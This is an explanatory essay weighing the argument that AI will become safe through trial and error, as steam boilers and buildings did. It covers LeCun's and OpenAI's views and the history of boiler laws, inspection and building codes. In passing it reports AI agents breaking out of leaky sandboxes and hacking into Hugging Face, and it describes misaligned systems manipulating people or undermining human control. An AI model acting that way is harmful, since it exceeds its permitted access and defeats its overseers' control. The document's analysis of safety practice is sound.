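# How Engineering Fields Became Safe by Learning from Failures, and What That Implies for AI

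## What is the argument from engineering?

The argument from engineering is the view that people will make artificial intelligence (AI) safe in roughly the way they made aircraft, bridges, cars and software safe, by putting designs into use, studying what goes wrong and correcting it. Its proponents include some eminent researchers and at least one leading AI company. They use it mainly in reply to people who fear that very capable AI could escape human control, and who want developers either to solve the central safety problems before building such systems or to slow down.

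Much of that dispute concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), a misaligned system might, for example, act for its user in ways that have harmful side effects, influence people to do things they otherwise would not do, or undermine human control. Alignment is only part of AI safety. An assistant that helps a fraudster has done what its user intended, and OpenAI classifies that kind of harm separately, as misuse.

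### LeCun's turbojets

The best-known advocate of the argument is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded the company AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now worry deeply about where the technology is going, but LeCun doesn't share their concern.

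LeCun set out the comparison at length in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He was answering a claim he attributed to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others like him, that if the makers of a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) got it even slightly wrong, it would take over as soon as someone switched it on. To LeCun, this was like imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people aboard without testing it, which nobody would be stupid enough to do. He said airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet (an early type of jet engine) to blow up, he said, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise, which in his view the pessimists lack.

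In a note inserted into this answer, TIME's editors wrote that the trial and error that produced today's level of aviation safety resulted in thousands of passenger deaths. The note does not refute LeCun, who never claimed that the process was painless. Aviation could learn from its crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left everyone else alive to work out why. Such a crash is a survivable failure, meaning that even if everyone aboard dies, the harm is limited enough that other people remain able to investigate and correct the failure.

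Besides appealing to trial and error, LeCun proposed a principle for designing a superintelligent system, though he conceded that nobody yet had a good design for one. Engineers would hard-wire a set of objectives into the system so that, by construction, it could not produce an output that violated them. Choosing those objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

LeCun made the same case in July 2025 at the AI for Good summit, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said the chance that some AI system would do something dangerous to at least some people was about the same as the chance that your next jetliner would blow up. He expected systems at the level of a rat or a cat to come before any at the level of a human, which would leave time to work out the safety. But he granted that designing the guardrails was "not a solved problem".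 His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world, while AI is hardly regulated. LeCun replied that AI products for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already need careful testing and government authorization, and that chatbots do not because their risk of major harm is small.

The events of 2026 have not changed LeCun's mind. In July, AI agents from OpenAI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called this and similar incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. An accident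 investigator might reason the same way, and LeCun may well be right about the cause. But a leading developer did not prevent the incident, so it supports his diagnosis more than his lack of concern.

At the 2026 VivaTech technology fair, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he cited email as a precedent, saying that it brought spam and scams and that people fixed those too. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI evolves gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and rule humanity.

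Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, also appeals to engineering experience in arguing against fear of superintelligence. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people who voice this fear inside AI companies have never worked where disciplined engineers build products for real users. His complaint is that they lack the right experience, which matters only if the experience of older fields applies to AI.

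### OpenAI's continuous path

OpenAI has its own version of the argument, although LeCun accuses its chief executive of needlessly terrifying the public. The company's 2025 statement contrasts two views of the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person.

OpenAI says it used to hold a "discontinuous" view of AGI, in which AGI arrives at a single moment when systems leap from toy problems to changing the world. Earlier systems don't much resemble AGI on this view, so developers can only rehearse for that moment, treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now holds a "continuous" view, in which the first AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system". It therefore practices what it calls iterative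 deployment, which means releasing a model, watching how people use and misuse it, and applying the lessons to the next model's safeguards. It concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". According to OpenAI, people who expected a sudden leap thought releasing ChatGPT was harmful to safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

The statement is more qualified than its slogans suggest. OpenAI wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It said some future models might carry unacceptable risks, and that it might restrict those models to secure settings or trusted users. It also borrowed aerospace and nuclear power's practice of layering defences, so that an incident happens only if all of them fail.

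OpenAI's example of the old way of thinking was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disputed that history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which made it an early case of iterative deployment, and that none of this rested on a belief in a sudden leap. He worried that a company that looks back on its caution as a mistake may place the burden of proof on those who warn of danger, and go on releasing models until someone produces overwhelming evidence that the danger is imminent. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a version of the disputed passage in which OpenAI called the earlier caution "disproportionate".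 The company's page now has the slightly milder word "outsized".

Other critics used the comparison with engineering to argue against OpenAI's approach. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that it amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry could get away with it. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit that description.

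OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a later example, the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment. The case is fair evidence that a developer can learn from failures while few people are exposed to them, and equally that testing before use had missed something. By November, OpenAI was describing separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

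### The failure-learning loop

LeCun's "fine tuning" and OpenAI's iterative deployment both follow the failure-learning loop, which has five steps: deploy a design, observe a failure, diagnose its cause, fix it, and apply the fix to every copy. The steps depend on one another, as a hypothetical defect in an ordinary product can illustrate.

Suppose a company sells 40,000 folding ladders, each with a hinge that a steel pin locks open. The company rates the ladder for 150 kilograms, and a new pin holds 600. Designers build in this safety margin, which is strength or capacity beyond the expected demand, to cover heavy users, rough handling and whatever they failed to think of. Here the margin is a factor of four. Selling the ladders is the *deploy* step.

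In the first year, three ladders fold with someone on them, and two people break their wrists. Eleven other owners write to the company to say that the hinge slipped and then caught. Those eleven slips are near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not. They point to the same fault as the collapses, and there are nearly four times as many. The company can *observe* the pattern only because owners complain and somebody in the office reads the letters.

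To *diagnose* the fault, an engineer asks for the fourteen ladders back and notices that they all came from coastal towns. Salt air has corroded the pins until they hold barely 100 kilograms. Nobody noticed the corrosion for months because the safety margin kept the weakened pins strong enough for normal use. Without the diagnosis, the company might have fitted a thicker pin of the same steel, which would eventually have corroded too.

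The *fix* is a stainless steel pin. To *spread* it, the company changes the drawing for new ladders, sends a replacement pin to every owner, and warns rival firms that use the same hinge. If it changed only the drawing, the 40,000 ladders already in people's garages would keep rusting.

Did it work? In the second year one ladder collapses, down from three. But the count means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use over which one counts failures, such as flights, miles or hours. For ladders a sensible unit is the climb. If owners made 2 million climbs in the first year, three collapses come to 1.5 per million. Now suppose that news of the accidents put people off, so that they made only 700,000 climbs in the second year. One collapse then comes to about 1.4 per million, and the ladders are about as dangerous as before. (With so few collapses, chance alone could also account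 for a drop from three to one.)

The ladder company could easily learn from its failures because they were survivable, an engineer could examine the broken part, and each year's ladder was nearly the same as the last. Critics of the argument doubt that these conditions will hold for advanced AI.

### Three claims in one

When LeCun says that AI will become safe the way jetliners did, he is making at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

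One claim in the argument is that these fields became safe. Judging that claim requires failure rates, which need a unit of exposure. LeCun's 2025 comparison shows how easy it is to leave that unit out. The chance that your next jetliner will blow up is a risk per flight, while the chance that some AI system will harm at least some people covers every system and every use, without counting either. Nobody can call the two risks equal until someone decides how much use of AI corresponds to one flight.

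The argument also claims that learning from failures made these fields safe. But accident rates can also fall because of better materials, theory good enough to predict trouble in advance, tests that catch defects before anyone gets hurt, laws that force laggards to adopt known precautions, or changes in how people use the product. LeCun's own answer to TIME mixes several of these causes. In his joke about the untested transatlantic jet, he praises testing before anyone boards, and by mentioning thermodynamics he credits theory. Only the decades of fine-tuning suggest learning from failures in service, such as those behind the thousands of deaths the editors mention. Thompson's objection adds regulation as a cause. How much each cause contributed matters a good deal for AI. If theory and prior testing accounted for most of the improvement in aviation safety, then aviation is a precedent for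 doing more of both before release, and a poor one for releasing early in order to learn.

LeCun and OpenAI both argue that AI will become safe in a similar way, but their arguments depend on different assumptions. LeCun regards large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level intelligence, and he expects another design to get there. If he is right, many of the failures that engineers study today are failures of a design that will be replaced, and the new design will need its own long refinement. OpenAI's argument instead requires today's models to resemble future ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Both arguments require the worst failures along the way to be survivable, which the people most afraid of AI deny.

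A reader could agree that flying became safe but doubt that engineers learned most of what they know from crashes. Someone could also accept both claims and still think AI is a special case. The histories that follow, from steam boilers to software, test the first two claims. Whether AI is a special case depends on facts about AI that cannot be learned from accident records, and later sections discuss that question.

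## How did steam boilers stop exploding?

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers, insurers and governments took most of the century to control the problem. They had many failures to study, but for decades they lacked a reliable way to find the causes and get the fixes to everyone who ran a boiler.

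Boilers became more dangerous as steam pressures rose. According to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries, James Watt's engines typically ran on steam below atmospheric pressure, which is about 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Inventors had known how to make steam at much higher pressures since the 1670s. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States used it to build smaller, more powerful engines. Bartrip notes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 psi and seldom exploded, while Trevithick and others used pressures above 30 psi. By 1852, American law allowed steamboats to run at up to 110 psi.

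Few of the people in charge of these boilers understood them. A British factory inspector doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. He knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Some American steamboat engineers apprenticed for only three months.

### Why boilers burst

A boiler bursts when the pressure inside exceeds what its weakest part can bear, so either the metal has lost strength, or it never had enough, or somebody has let the pressure climb. For a paper of 1866, the chief engineer of an English boiler insurer, Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, collected 1,046 explosions that had killed 4,076 people. He could assign a cause to 649 of them:

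| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Wear and corrosion | 145 |
| Excess pressure | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes, usually too weak | 119 |
| Low water, mineral scale or bad setting | 114 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 |

Corrosion was dangerous because brickwork often hid it. At Sheffield in 1865, a plate burst after a leaking seam had corroded it to an eighth of an inch thick in about eighteen months. Excess pressure often came from tampering with the safety valve, a weighted plug that lifts to let steam out when the pressure gets too high. Attendants who wanted more power wedged the valve shut or put bricks on it. Some makers used brittle or badly rolled plate, or strained the metal by forcing rivets through holes that did not line up.

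Low water was a particular problem on steamboats. The pump that fed the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fires burning to save time. As the water boiled away, the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. This is why the great majority of steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

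Once a boiler's metal tore, the water inside did most of the damage. Under pressure, it was far hotter than its normal boiling point. When the tear released that pressure, much of the water turned to steam at once, which ripped the boiler further open and hurled the pieces. Marten warned that investigators mistook the effects of an explosion for its cause. The damage looked so severe that many people assumed steam alone could not have caused it.

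### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. That spring the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, set up a committee to find out why boilers exploded. The committee had no money for experiments and planned to send questionnaires. But Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham read about it in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500. Historians regard the money as the first federal grant for scientific research.

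The experimenters built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one in a brick furnace. They used them to test the theories then in circulation:

- **Exploding gas.** Many people believed that steam broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the hydrogen then exploded. The experiments showed that it did not break down.
- **Flashing water.** Engineers also thought that water entering a boiler full of overheated steam turned instantly into vapor at enormous pressure. When the experimenters injected water, the pressure fell, and the more they injected, the further it fell.
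- **Sudden pressure.** River men held that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. The committee raised the pressure gradually in a test boiler in an abandoned quarry, and it exploded anyway.

A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. The Institute also criticized the taps that engineers used to judge the water level. A glass tube would have been better, but according to Langlois and colleagues, glass that stayed clear in contact with steam wasn't available until around 1850.

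The Institute sent Congress its reports in 1836 and 1837. It had burst boilers on purpose, with instruments attached, and learned things that wreckage could not have shown. But few people on the rivers heard about the findings. The Institute's journal published the report on explosions, and printers made only 500 other copies. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce still attributed explosions partly to spray that turned to steam when it met overheated vapor, the flashing-water theory that the experiments had refuted. The Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of long extracts in 1849. Even so, Marten found that a jury in Leicester had accepted the exploding-gas theory in 1866, and *Boiler Explosions* records that an American trade magazine was still debunking "explosive electricity" in 1872.

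### Two steamboat laws

Congress was slow to regulate steamboats. Owners opposed regulation, experts disagreed about the causes of explosions, and many politicians doubted that the federal government had the power to interfere with private property, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002). Then in April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people. By July Congress had passed the country's first federal safety regulation, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

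The law was weak. Owners had to get their boilers inspected every six months, but they paid the inspector themselves, at five dollars a visit. The act did not define a sound boiler or require a pressure test. The Senate committee reported in 1840 that some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the boat, taking the master's word that all was well. The act also ordered crews to open the safety valve at every stop. The committee pointed out that this emptied the boiler faster and made an explosion more likely unless the pump kept running. Another clause treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had little money to pay damages.

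The U.S. Congress passed another steamboat safety law in August 1852. It required federal inspectors to test the boilers of every passenger steamboat once a year by filling them with water and pumping it to one and a half times the working pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a boiler that fails this test leaks or cracks without exploding. The inspectors also licensed engineers and could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Boats also had to be able to supply water to their boilers while stopped.

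To judge the two laws, Langlois and colleagues used new estimates of traffic on the western rivers. The exposure is the person-mile, one passenger or crew member traveling one mile. Their yearly figures add up to these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1848–1852 | 69 | 899 | 8.1 | 106 |
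| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

By 1850, steamboat explosions per mile had fallen by almost four-fifths, before the stronger law existed. Newspaper readers would still have thought steamboats were getting more dangerous, because traffic had grown nineteenfold and the number of explosions had quadrupled. The historian John Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" described an unregulated system that failed until public outcry and expert advice pushed Congress to act. The falling rate counts against his account of the unregulated system. Langlois and colleagues credit the early improvement largely to boilermakers and mechanics who kept making small changes to an engine whose basic form had settled by the late 1830s. The design was stable, meaning that it changed little enough for lessons from earlier engines to apply to later ones.

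The law of 1852 still seems to have helped a good deal. Using a statistical model, Langlois and colleagues found that it was associated with a sharp drop in both explosions and deaths, whereas the 1838 law had no measurable effect. They estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, rather than the actual 2.2. For 1860 the estimate was 3.7 and the actual rate was 2.2, which suggests that some of the improvement would have come later without the law. The law's effect is hard to measure more precisely because stronger wrought-iron boiler ends came into wide use just before it, as did the "doctor," a separate pump that fed the boilers while the boat stood still.

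Federal backing did not guarantee that a fix worked. By 1855 the Treasury had put the Evans safety guard on hundreds of steamboats. The guard contained a metal alloy that melted when the boiler overheated, which warned the engineer. The idea came out of the same scientific work as the Franklin Institute's experiments, but *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that the guard apparently did not work well. Engineers called it "humbug", and by the early 1860s their resistance had ended its use.

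Yearly inspection also failed to prevent the worst steamboat disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, grossly overloaded with Union soldiers going home from Confederate prisons, exploded upriver from Memphis and killed more than a thousand people. A mechanic had patched a leaking boiler only days before, and a yearly test cannot catch a bad repair made after the test. Congress passed another safety act in 1866.

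### Insurers who inspected

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* complained that hundreds of high-pressure boilers sat in the cellars of New York workshops, and that the city had not regulated them even after a terrible explosion. In Britain, Bartrip's figures show 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths for the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths for the 1860s. Better records and the spread of steam explain part of the rise. There was no official register of boilers from which to calculate a rate per boiler, so Bartrip compared deaths with the horsepower of fixed engines and found that deaths grew faster from about 1840 to 1869. The death rate on land in Britain therefore seems to have been rising while American rivers were getting safer.

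Boilers kept exploding partly because hardly anyone investigated the explosions properly. Until the 1880s, the only official inquiry into a British boiler explosion on land was the coroner's inquest, which was held only when someone died, so non-fatal explosions and near misses went unexamined. Juries knew little about boilers and usually returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn said owners took these verdicts as license to keep neglecting their boilers. In 1870, the government refused the Barnstaple coroner's request to pay for an expert witness.

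The Manchester Steam Users' Association, a private body that Fairbairn helped to found in the 1850s, sent inspectors to its members' boilers, and insurance companies soon offered inspection and cover together. The Senate committee had complained in 1840 that insurance reduced the owner's risk without reducing the public's. Insurance combined with inspection worked differently, because an insurer that had to pay for every explosion, and could refuse to cover a bad boiler, had a reason to find corrosion before it caused one.

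Marten argued that such inspectors should climb inside the boiler and its flues. He thought the water-pressure test was good for checking new boilers, but dangerously corroded old boilers had passed it at double their working pressure. His records show how much the investigations improved. In the list he published in 1866, 38 percent of the explosions had no clear cause. He attributed only eight of the 219 British explosions over the next four years to outside or uncertain causes. But knowing the causes did not stop the explosions, and those 219 killed 315 people.

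In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began the same business in 1866. By January 1888, according to the engineering handbook *Steam*, it had inspected 799,582 boilers (presumably counting repeat visits) and found 522,873 defects. Each defect was a chance to learn without an explosion, and the owner could repair it for the price of some plate and rivets. But Hartford could inspect only the boilers of owners who bought its policies, and it still counted about one explosion a day across the country in 1897. To measure how much inspection helped, we would have to compare insured boilers with uninsured ones and allow for the likelihood that careful owners were more eager to buy insurance.

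### From Brockton to a national code

On 20 March 1905 an old boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and more than fifty people died. Massachusetts responded in 1907 with legally binding rules for boilers. Other states began to write their own, and manufacturers faced the prospect of different rules in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore set out to write a single code. It published its first boiler code, dated 1914, in 1915. Many states eventually adopted the code as law.

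A boiler code turns past experience into numbers that a designer can calculate and an inspector can check, much as a building code does for floors and exits. It sets the strength of the metal, the thickness of the plate, the design of the joints and the capacity of the safety valves. The central calculation is short. Imagine slicing a cylindrical boiler in half lengthwise. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter times the length, and two strips of metal, one on each side, hold them together. Dividing the force by the area of the strips gives the stress in the metal:

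stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

The act of 1852 had already described a standard boiler, 42 inches across, with plate a quarter of an inch thick and a working pressure of 110 psi. The stress in its shell is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 psi, and rises to 13,860 psi during the yearly test at 165 psi. If corrosion eats away half the plate's thickness, as it could within two years, the stress at working pressure becomes 18,480 psi, more than the boiler bore during its test.

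ASME's code set an explicit safety margin by allowing a new boiler only a fifth of the stress that would break it. If the steel breaks at 55,000 psi and the riveted seams keep 70 percent of the plate's strength, a seam would fail at 38,500 psi, so the code allows 7,700. At 110 psi, the 42-inch boiler would then need plate 0.3 inches thick, so an inspector would reject the quarter-inch plate of 1852.

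### What made the difference

Accidents did more to prompt government action than to explain why boilers burst. The *Helen McGregor* explosion led to the federal grant, the *Moselle* to the law of 1838, and Brockton to the Massachusetts rules, but none of them taught engineers much about the causes. Engineers learned those from the Institute's experiments, from daily work with the machines, and from people like Marten who compared hundreds of cases. Laws helped most when they came with competent inspectors and a definite test, as in 1852 and again after 1907. Better steel must have helped too, but its share is hard to isolate because owners used stronger metal partly to run at higher pressures. If plate strength and pressure both double, the safety margin stays the same.

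Boilers took so long to become safe mainly because no single group had everything needed to prevent explosions. The Franklin Institute could explain them well but had no authority over owners. The inspectors of 1838 had authority but no standard to apply. Insurers employed skilled inspectors, but they covered only owners who chose to buy insurance. Boilers on land also came in dozens of shapes, so a lesson about one did not always apply to another. Meanwhile, the number in use kept growing, and most victims were workers or travelers who had no say in how the boilers were run.

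The computer scientist Nancy Leveson saw the same pattern in software engineering. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) argues that in both fields people put the technology to work before the science behind it was well developed. In a passage quoted in *Steam coming out of your subroutines?*, she wrote that people had invented extremely useful but potentially dangerous things before, and that they could learn from the past instead of repeating its mistakes. The comparison fits the early decades of high-pressure steam, when people installed thousands of boilers while blaming explosions on hydrogen. It fits less well with how boilers became safe, because boilermakers eventually had a formula that told them how much safer a thicker plate would be. Software engineers have no equivalent for a program, in which a single wrong line can cause a failure even if the rest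 is sound.

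## How were building codes rewritten after fires and earthquakes?

A building code sets the legal minimum for a building, from the width of its stairs to the sideways force its frame must withstand. In the United States, private associations write most of these rules, as ASME did for boilers. Building officials on the Pacific coast founded one such association in 1922, and it published the first Uniform Building Code in 1927, as Turner (2004) recounts in *Seventy Years of the Riley Act*. The code became law only where a state or city adopted it, often with local amendments. A new edition came out every three years, but the revisions that followed a 1971 earthquake near Los Angeles took until 1978. The engineer Jonathan Stewart told the Los Angeles Times (2021) that researchers can propose changes "only after you've reached some degree of consensus".

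A new code applies to new buildings and major alterations, but owners can generally keep using old buildings as they are. The main reason is money. Adding steel to a design costs little, while strengthening a finished building means tearing out walls and moving the tenants. In *A Policy Guide to Steel Moment-Frame Construction*, Hamburger (2000) estimated that upgrading a steel-framed building cost roughly $10 to $30 per square foot, compared with $70 to $125 for the shell of a new one. He noted that owners rarely recover this cost through reduced earthquake losses, unless a collapse would kill many people or interrupt valuable operations. So a better code makes a city safer only as fast as people put up new buildings, unless a separate law requires owners to strengthen old ones.

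### Doors, stairs and cladding

On 30 December 1903, a stage light set fire to the scenery at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, which had opened five weeks earlier and was advertised as fireproof. About 600 people died. Many had reached exits but could not use them because curtains hid the doors, gates blocked the stairs or the latches were unfamiliar. Chicago and other cities then required theatres to have clearly marked exits with doors that opened outward. The fire also led to the invention of the panic bar, which unlatches a door when a crowd presses against it. But the theatre had broken existing rules, and city officials had let it open with its fire equipment unfinished.

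On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, most of them young immigrant women. Some died behind a locked door on the ninth floor. State law already forbade factories to lock their doors during working hours, but a jury acquitted the owners because prosecutors had to prove that the owners knew the door was locked. New York set up a commission to investigate its factories. Within a few years, legislators required fire drills, ordered sprinklers in many tall factories, and limited the number of workers on a floor to what the exits could handle.

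Engineers learned little that was new from either fire. People understood before 1903 that a crowd cannot escape through a door that won't open. The deaths made politicians willing to impose the cost of better exits and to pay for more inspectors to check them.

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread to the building's new cladding and killed 72 people. The cladding was made of thin aluminium sheets bonded to a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. England's regulations already required outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", but the official guidance let designers rely on a test of how flames spread across a panel's surface, which revealed little about how the whole wall would burn. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* examined years of earlier warnings to the government about combustible cladding. In a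 large test in 2001, panels with the same kind of core had burned violently, but officials kept the result confidential and left the guidance unchanged, and nobody passed the lesson on to the people choosing cladding.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres high. The existing blocks have taken much longer. Figures from England's housing ministry, in MHCLG's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026), show that by the end of July 2026 it was tracking 4,697 residential buildings with unsafe cladding. Owners had finished work on 39 percent of them and had not started on 46 percent. High-rises with Grenfell's type of cladding, which the government tackled first, had reached 93 percent. In November 2026 members of Parliament were examining a bill to speed up the rest, as Apps (2026) reported in *Will the government's new remediation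 bill actually work?*

The world's deadliest fire in a residential building since 1980 happened while that work was still going on. It started on 26 November 2025 at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong estate of 31-storey towers, and killed 168 people. Contractors had covered the towers in bamboo scaffolding and netting for repairs. According to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong wraps up probe into 'preventable' deadly fire* (2026), they had used materials that were not fire-retardant, allowed smoking, blocked escape routes and disabled fire systems. 吴 (2026) reported in *香港宏福苑火灾627页报告* that seven towers burned and that alarms sounded in time in only two of them.

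The code also had a gap. Professors from Hong Kong Polytechnic University told the inquiry that local rules deal largely with fires that start indoors, whereas this one started outside (Wong, 2026, *Wang Fuk Court fire result of 'systemic failure' in policy*). *Wang Fuk Court blaze not first of its kind, 'except in magnitude'* (Wong, 2026) quotes an expert who compared the fire with Grenfell and an earlier one in Hong Kong's Garley Building. Closing submissions to the inquiry urged the city to phase out bamboo scaffolding (Ma, 2026, *Tai Po fire inquiry panel calls for bamboo scaffolding to be phased out*). Phasing it out would remove some of the fuel but would not stop a contractor from switching off an alarm.

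### California's schools

Fire officials can learn from the small fires that happen every day, but severe earthquakes are so rare that California has had to base its seismic rules on only a few.

The Long Beach earthquake of 10 March 1933 killed 115 people, most of them under falling brickwork that had no steel reinforcement. It destroyed 70 schools and seriously damaged another 120, but the classrooms were empty because it struck at 5:54 in the evening.

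California passed two laws within three months. One, the Riley Act, made local governments regulate construction. It also required most new buildings to withstand a sideways force of at least 2 percent of their total design load, or a set wind pressure if that strained the building more. A building with a design load of 1,000 tons had to resist a push of at least 20 tons. Engineers now consider that requirement far too low, but Turner credits it with a marked improvement. It also effectively ended the construction of unreinforced brick buildings in the state.

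The Field Act, signed one month after the earthquake, covered public schools. Olson's *Legislative Politics and Seismic Safety* attributes the state's speed to preparatory work that engineers had been doing since the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake. The act mainly changed how construction is checked. Schools follow much the same design rules as other buildings, but a state office reviews the plans, an approved inspector watches the work continuously, and everyone from the architect to the contractor reports on it under penalty of perjury.

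The California Seismic Safety Commission's *The Field Act and its Relative Effectiveness in Reducing Earthquake Damage* (2009) compared losses in later earthquakes:

| Earthquake | Field Act schools | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kern County, 1952 | under 1% | 50% (schools built before the act) |
| San Fernando, 1971 | 0.16% (Los Angeles school district) | 1.8% (buildings across the county) |
| Coalinga, 1983 | about 3% | about 18% (private buildings) |
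| Northridge, 1994 | 0.11% (Los Angeles school district) | 1.3% (buildings across the county) |

The percentages can be compared only within a row. The 1971 figures are losses as a share of the property's assessed value, for example, while those for 1994 are based on claims for federal disaster aid. The comparison buildings also differ. In 1952 they were mostly schools not designed for earthquakes, and at Coalinga much of the damage was to old brick buildings, so those two rows are better evidence of the effect of having seismic rules at all than of the effect of strict inspection.

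A juvenile detention centre built in 1965 comes closer to a fair test of the Field Act. The same architects, engineers and contractors worked on its school buildings, which fell under the act, and its other buildings, which did not. When an earthquake shook the whole site violently in 1971, the school buildings came through well, while the others suffered major damage. This is only one site, but it is good evidence that the act's extra rules and checks made a difference.

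The Commission's inspection data from Northridge are weaker evidence. Inspectors declared 1.1 percent of public school buildings unsafe, against 3.6 percent of private school buildings and 4.6 percent of small commercial buildings of similar construction. But the public school figure is a percentage of roughly all the buildings on the campuses surveyed, while the other two are percentages of inspected buildings only. If inspectors mostly visited buildings that looked damaged, this difference exaggerates the gap.

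### Concrete that crumbled

The San Fernando earthquake of 9 February 1971 killed 65 people, most of them at two hospitals, according to FEMA, the federal disaster agency. At one, a veterans' hospital, 49 people died in a building built in 1925, before the seismic codes. The other, Olive View, had been open for only a month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Like a Battleship,' Olive View Is Built to Ride Waves*, a county commission found that Olive View complied with the code and that the code itself had shortcomings. One block had an open ground storey, with the floors above held up on columns.

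American codes aim to stop an ordinary building from collapsing in the strongest shaking, because keeping it undamaged would cost too much. To prevent collapse, the building's parts need to be ductile, meaning that they bend a long way before they break. Plain concrete is brittle, so builders put steel bars inside concrete columns. But when an earthquake bends a column back and forth, the bars can buckle outward and the concrete between them can crumble. Steel hoops called ties, wrapped closely around the bars, hold the core together.

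Engineers knew this before Olive View failed. Blume, Newmark and Corning had published design methods for ductile concrete in 1961, according to Structure magazine. The code adopted them in 1967, but only for frames in buildings over 160 feet high. After the San Fernando earthquake, the 1976 edition brought the code's concrete rules close to today's.

The 1994 Northridge earthquake was the first big test of those rules. Inspectors judged about 200 concrete buildings unsafe to enter. Buildings from after 1980 mostly performed as intended, with exceptions such as two parking garages only about six years old. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the hospital that replaced Olive View had no structural damage after shaking similar to that of 1971, though it had to suspend operations temporarily. The new concrete rules weren't the only reason it held up, because a 1972 law had put hospitals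 under checks modelled on the Field Act.

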